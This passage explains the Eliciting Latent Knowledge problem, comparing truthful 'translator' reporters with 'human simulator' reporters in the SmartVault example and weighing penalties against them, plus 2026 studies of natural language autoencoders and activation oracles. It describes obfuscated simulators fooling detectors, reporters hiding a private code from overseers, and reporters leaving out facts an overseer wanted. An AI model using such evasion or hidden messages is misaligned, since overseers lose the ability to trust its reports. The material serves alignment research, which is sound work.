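| Predictor | Size of translator | Smallest reporter that fits labels for group A | Smallest reporter that fits labels for groups A, B and C |
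|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5,000 bits | Translator | Translator |
| Medium | 12,000 bits | Plain simulator | Translator |
| Large | 20,000 bits | Plain simulator | Educated simulator |

With the medium predictor, better labels and the penalty are both needed, because the labels rule out the smaller simulators and the penalty rules out the educated one. A better-informed simulator is therefore easier to beat on size, but only if the training data require its extra knowledge. With the large predictor, training selects the educated simulator, which misses the 100 thefts in group D. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious limit to how large a translator might have to be.

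A simulator could also save space by reusing the predictor's own model of people. This probably helps least with a human who has learned science that nobody yet knows, since the predictor is unlikely to contain a model of such a person. Christiano and colleagues mostly set reuse aside, because preventing it would still leave reporters that model humans from scratch. A reporter could also store a procedure for doing research instead of the results. The procedure might be much shorter, but it would take a long time to run.

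### Computation time

Penalizing running time looks better suited to catching simulators that reason for a long time. The patient observer may have to check 161,700 combinations of three vulnerabilities. If each check takes one step, and a translator can answer by reading 10,000 of the predictor's variables at one step each, the translator is about 16 times as fast. An educated observer has more possibilities to check, and a human with AI assistants may need far more computation still. The Alignment Research Center considers simulating the limit of a process in which AI helps humans train another AI, which helps them train the next. It concedes that this simulator might be too slow or complex, or might even answer every question correctly. But anyone relying on its slowness would have to show that it matters on the training data.

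Translation can also become slow. With ten trillion variables in the predictor, the translator might have to read a great many of them to answer almost any question. In the example above, the penalty would favor the simulator if the translator needed to read more than 161,700 variables.

Christiano and colleagues nevertheless find this penalty more promising than the one on size. The predictor has already done the difficult inference to forecast the video, and a translator can reuse the result, whereas a simulator has to repeat that inference from the observations. The translator's advantage could grow as the predictor improves.

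The truthful reporter's speed advantage disappears if the training cases are easy. The simulator then needs only a modest search through human ideas, which takes the same amount of computation however large the predictor becomes. Making the cases harder helps only if the predictor can solve them, so encrypted messages are no use. The trainers need cases that the predictor solves quickly and a simulator solves slowly, and for which they know the right answer. They must also ensure that the simulator has no easier way to save time than becoming a truthful reporter.

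It might be enough for the penalties to make the fastest reporter use translation as one of several tricks. That reporter would have to contain a translator, which Christiano and colleagues hoped imitative generalization could separate from the other tricks. They thought it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that they could improve the penalties enough to get such a reporter.

### Beliefs that come before facts

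A simulator depends on what the camera will eventually show, which the predictor works out last, while a translator can read the diamond's location earlier. The next penalty therefore counts both the reporter's computation and the predictor's computation up to the variables the reporter reads. Counting both prevents the reporter from avoiding the penalty by reading only the raw inputs and repeating the predictor's work itself.

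Suppose the predictor works through events in 100 steps. At step 20 a robber steals the diamond behind a screen that shows a picture of it, and at step 90 the screen rips. The translator can answer "No" after step 20, but the simulator has to wait until step 90 to find out whether a human will notice.

But suppose a robber hacks the camera at step 10 and will steal the diamond at step 20 only if nobody can ever find out. At step 10 the theft is still uncertain, but it is already certain that no human will believe the diamond is gone. A reporter could stop as soon as it had an argument that either the diamond will be safe or humans will think it is, and so answer "Yes" at step 10, before the translator could answer. If this shortcut ever saves computation during training, the penalty favors it.

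The shortcut should work less well when the simulated human notices more, because it takes longer to establish that they will find no clue. If the evaluator saw everything, the simulator could never work out what they believe before working out what is true. In group D, though, the educated human notices nothing either, so the shortcut helps the educated simulator as much as the plain one.

Several contest entries limited how many of the predictor's variables a reporter could read. The Alignment Research Center replied that establishing what a human will believe sometimes takes fewer variables than establishing what is true. Making the reporter read the same few variables every time avoids this problem, but it may also prevent a truthful translator from working, because a predictor that keeps a running list of claims about the world might record a theft in a different place each time.

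### A dictionary for one predictor

A translator is specific to one predictor. For example, it might determine whether there is a diamond in the room by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would be meaningless in a predictor with a different layout. A simulator needs only the videos and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way. Christiano and colleagues consider penalizing a reporter according to the logarithm of the number of predictors with which it gives plausible answers.

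A penalty on reporters that work with many different predictors catches every simulator that reads only the observations, however well informed the simulated human is. But a simulator can avoid the penalty by storing a description of one particular predictor. Before answering a question, it checks a random part of the actual predictor against the description and outputs nonsense if they differ, so it works only with that predictor.

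Whether the escape works depends on how long the predictor's description is. In the example with the large predictor, the translator takes 20,000 bits and the educated simulator 14,500. If describing the predictor takes 50,000 bits, the simulator grows to 64,500, much longer than the translator. But a very large predictor can have a short description, like a model of physics in which every atom obeys the same few laws. If 5,000 bits are enough, the simulator takes 19,500, slightly fewer than the translator.

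A real predictor also has to represent the world's initial state, including the people in it, which takes a long description. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this makes the penalty work, but they don't consider the question settled. They think the penalty has significant promise when the reporter is much simpler than the predictor, which they believe is the typical case.

### Disguised simulators

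Two contest entries extended this idea by penalizing any reporter that is easy to convert into one that works with many predictors. Other entries tried to detect the human model inside a simulator directly. For example, trainers could train a second model on the reporter's internal activity to predict human behavior that the reporter's training did not cover, such as how people answer questions they are unsure about. They would penalize the reporter if the second model succeeded.

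The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is an obfuscated simulator. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but its workings are of no use for anything else. Cryptographers widely consider a very strong form of obfuscation possible, and a much weaker form would defeat these entries. If obfuscating the 14,500-bit simulator added 1,000 bits, the result would still be smaller than the 20,000-bit translator. Undoing the obfuscation could be harder than learning to predict humans from scratch, in which case the reporter would not help the second model.

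A better-informed simulator might avoid the penalty even without a disguise. The trainers can test the second model only on the behavior of real people, and a reporter that reasons like someone with much more knowledge may not help much in predicting what ordinary labelers believe.

### Stories that have to fit together

A simulator's answers can each look reasonable but together form a strange pattern. In the transistor example, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to a successful defense, so the camera will show a diamond about half the time. Whenever it does, tampering and a successful defense seem equally likely to a human who doesn't understand the memory accesses.

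Over many such cases, the plain simulator therefore reports tampering about 25% of the time, a safe diamond about 25% of the time, and both well under 1% of the time. If the two events were independent, they would coincide in about 6% of cases. The translator's figures are 49%, 1% and about 0.5%, which is consistent with independence. In the simulator's answers, each event seems to prevent the other, because a human needs only one of them to explain the picture. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalizing such correlations, which doesn't require anyone to know what the memory accesses do. People only have to notice that the predictor's forecasts show a diamond on screen far more often than they would expect.

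A simulated human who has learned about memory corruption uses the same probabilities as the predictor, so a reporter that simulates this human also reports 49%, 1% and 0.5%, and passes the check. The check can catch such a reporter only where the human's model still differs from the predictor's. Those are the dangerous cases, but there are fewer of them, and people have to think to examine the right feature of the log.

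A simulator could also learn to satisfy the check. It would start from ordinary human answers, look for suspicious correlations and adjust the answers to remove them. Choosing the right adjustments requires information about where the human model is wrong, and running the full predictor many times to get it would be slow. But a model only slightly better than the human one might be enough. In an illustration by Christiano and colleagues, the human model has size N, the intermediate model 2N and the predictor 10¹² × N, so even heavy use of the intermediate model takes little computation compared with running the predictor. A simulator of somebody better informed than the people running the check already contains such a model. Such a simulator might even look more consistent than the translator, whose truthful answers will sometimes conflict with what people mistakenly expect.

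Christiano and colleagues still think that some consistency check might work. They compare it to questioning two witnesses who can't communicate. Complexity theorists have shown that a questioner can verify far more with two such witnesses than with one. If a reporter has to give compatible answers about many situations, without information about which others the trainers will ask about, honesty might be the easiest strategy.

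In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were probably most excited about asking *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. Humans expect a diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes to be there after 11. If the predictor represents these two facts with two strongly connected neurons, the translator's answers agree because of that connection, whereas a simulator's agree because it searched for a story that humans would find coherent. Training could reward only the first kind of consistency, but Christiano and colleagues had no good definition of a "reason" to put into a training objective.

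### Answers that jump

Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that reporters should change their answers gradually. For example, a robber might attempt ten thefts, putting up a fake screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost the same event, and the translator answers "No" to both. The plain simulator answers "No" nine times and then "Yes". If a better-informed human could recognize the tenth theft from some other trace, a simulator of that human would switch to "Yes" only where that trace disappeared.

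Training could penalize such jumps, but this requires a measure of how close two events are. The distance between the predictor's internal states is the obvious choice, but it fails if the predictor stores sentences. Adding the word "not" barely alters the state but greatly changes the situation it describes, so a truthful answer has to jump. Physical events can be abrupt too, as when a small change in a ball's momentum puts it somewhere quite different a few seconds later.

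### Usefulness to a second AI

The most popular prize-winning idea was to reward a reporter for answers that help another AI. The second AI might have to guess the predictor's internal activity, forecast later video or defend the vault. A simulator's answers contain nothing beyond what the observations imply, so they should help less than a translator's.

A simple reward for informative answers doesn't work, because a reporter can use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories a human would consider possible. Requiring that the second AI be able to use the answers makes this harder, but the two can develop a code. If "The diamond is still there" and "The diamond remains there" mean the same to a human, the choice between them can carry one bit, and 100 such choices can distinguish about 10³⁰ messages.

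Even if trainers remove variations in wording and require consistent answers, the reporter can still hide messages in its answers about facts that nobody can check. The Alignment Research Center's extreme example is what is happening on the far side of the moon. Trainers could ban irrelevant questions, but when tampering is possible, many relevant facts are equally hard to check, including whether tampering took place. A better-informed simulator has fewer uncertain facts to use, since more of its answers follow from the observations, but it needs only enough of them to carry the message.

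Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to turn activations into text, resemble this proposal in practice. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how training rewards the model that writes the text according to how well a second model can reconstruct the activations from it.

Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score can rule out a private code. Suppose the model that writes the descriptions swaps "the diamond is safe" and "the diamond is gone" in every one, and the model that reconstructs from them swaps the phrases back first. The reconstruction is as good as before, but anyone who reads the text at face value gets the wrong answer. The proof covers every consistent, reversible relabeling of the texts. A high score is therefore compatible with unreadable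 answers, though the proof does not show that training will produce them.

Denamganaï also looked for private codes in two trained systems by giving each system's descriptions to a reconstructor that had trained with a different writer. For the language model Qwen2.5-7B, this outside reconstructor did no worse than the one trained with the writer. For Gemma-3-12B, the writer's own reconstructor did better in some tests, which is a sign of private conventions.

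In both systems, the descriptions were good enough to tell which conversation they came from, but seldom good enough to show which detailed claims about it were true. This was a bigger problem than codes. Denamganaï had an AI judge rank nine accounts of a conversation, one true and eight with one or two altered claims. Scores were set so that 0% matched a judge who read unrelated evidence and 100% was a perfect ranking. Judges who read the descriptions scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, while those who read the conversation itself scored 92 to 100%.

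These facts were all visible in the conversation. A second test is closer to the SmartVault because it concerns whether a hint caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which the conversation alone doesn't settle. Denamganaï found out by running the model again without the hint. A linear probe found this information in the activations, but the reporter's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little of the information. So a reporter rewarded for being useful to a second AI left out a fact that its input contained and that an overseer would have wanted.

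The reward may be too crude. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) points out that descriptions can reflect the writer's prior knowledge instead of what is in the activations, and studies whether richer feedback can reward information that ordinary reconstruction misses. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) proposes tests on facts that a model can't or won't state, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. It checks that the facts are latent by asking the model for them directly in 32 ways.

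### Reporters trained on activations

Activation oracles, which are language models trained on examples with known answers to answer questions about another model's activations, are closer to the reporter in the SmartVault. In one common test, the other model has learned a secret word that it uses internally but never reveals, so reading its output isn't enough to find the word.

Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested ways to tell when four such oracles were right. The oracles' own statements of confidence were useless. When the possible answers were known in advance, having the oracle score each one worked best. Otherwise, the best guide was how often twenty sampled answers agreed. The SmartVault's owner could use the first method, since there are only two possible answers. But neither method would expose a simulator of a human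 who has no doubts, because the simulator would give "Yes" a high score every time.

More training on activations doesn't necessarily help. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that were trained further on activations from models with a secret word. An oracle could develop a blind spot for that concept instead of getting better at reading the activations. A team that trained its reporter heavily on one kind of theft would therefore have to check that the reporter could still detect it.

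These experiments concern rewards for usefulness and direct training on activations. They do not show whether a penalty on size, speed or late variables would favor a translator in a large model, which is the subject of the theoretical arguments.

### Heeding any alarm

If they had to protect people from a powerful AI with little time to prepare, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different combinations of penalties, network designs and training methods, rather than rely on one penalty. Some reporters would learn from very cautious labels and others from cases chosen to be as hard as possible for a simulator. They would also withhold some data from the predictor, so that it could not reliably infer what the human evaluators were capable of. Then they would distrust any plan for which even one reporter raised an alarm.

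The argument is that a reporter that does well in training and fails later has most likely failed by simulating a human, so it misses thefts that the human would miss. An alarm that no human would have raised is therefore worth taking seriously, even if no other reporter raises it. The argument fails if training rewards some reporters for raising alarms or for differing from the rest.

Under this rule, the group misses only the thefts that every member misses. Simulators of less-informed humans miss all the thefts that simulators of better-informed humans miss, so adding them to the educated simulator still leaves the 100 thefts in group D undetected. Adding a translator would reduce that number to zero, while adding fifty more simulators that miss the same thefts would not change it.

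Simulators with different blind spots would help, but acquiring their knowledge takes computation. Ten reporters could simulate people who had each learned a different tenth of the principles behind group D. At one unit of computation per principle, that takes 100 units of research, plus 10 for group C. The total is the same 110 units that the owner had ruled out for a single educated human.

In a majority vote among nineteen educated simulators and one translator, the simulators outvote the translator and all 100 thefts in group D are approved. Training reporters to agree with one another would be worse, because it would push the translator to change its answers.

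An owner who heeds every alarm will reject some sound plans. If each of twenty reporters wrongly rejects 1% of them, independently of the others, the group rejects about 18%, which leaves the owner more than 7,300 of the 9,000 sound plans to choose from. Detectors of unusual internal activity could provide further alarms, although Johnston and colleagues consider current detectors suitable only for low-stakes uses.

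The group's protection depends on whether it contains a translator. If each training run had an independent 5% chance of producing one, twenty runs would give a 64% chance of at least one. But if translation is larger and slower than simulation for this predictor, every run may fail for that same reason, and more runs won't help. When the reporters report no theft, the owner can't tell which situation this is, because a group of simulators also wouldn't report the thefts in group D. Christiano and colleagues think the combined methods could plausibly work for a predictor that merely has an unfamiliar model of the world. They expect the methods will almost certainly fail for a predictor large enough to run its own learning or planning processes.
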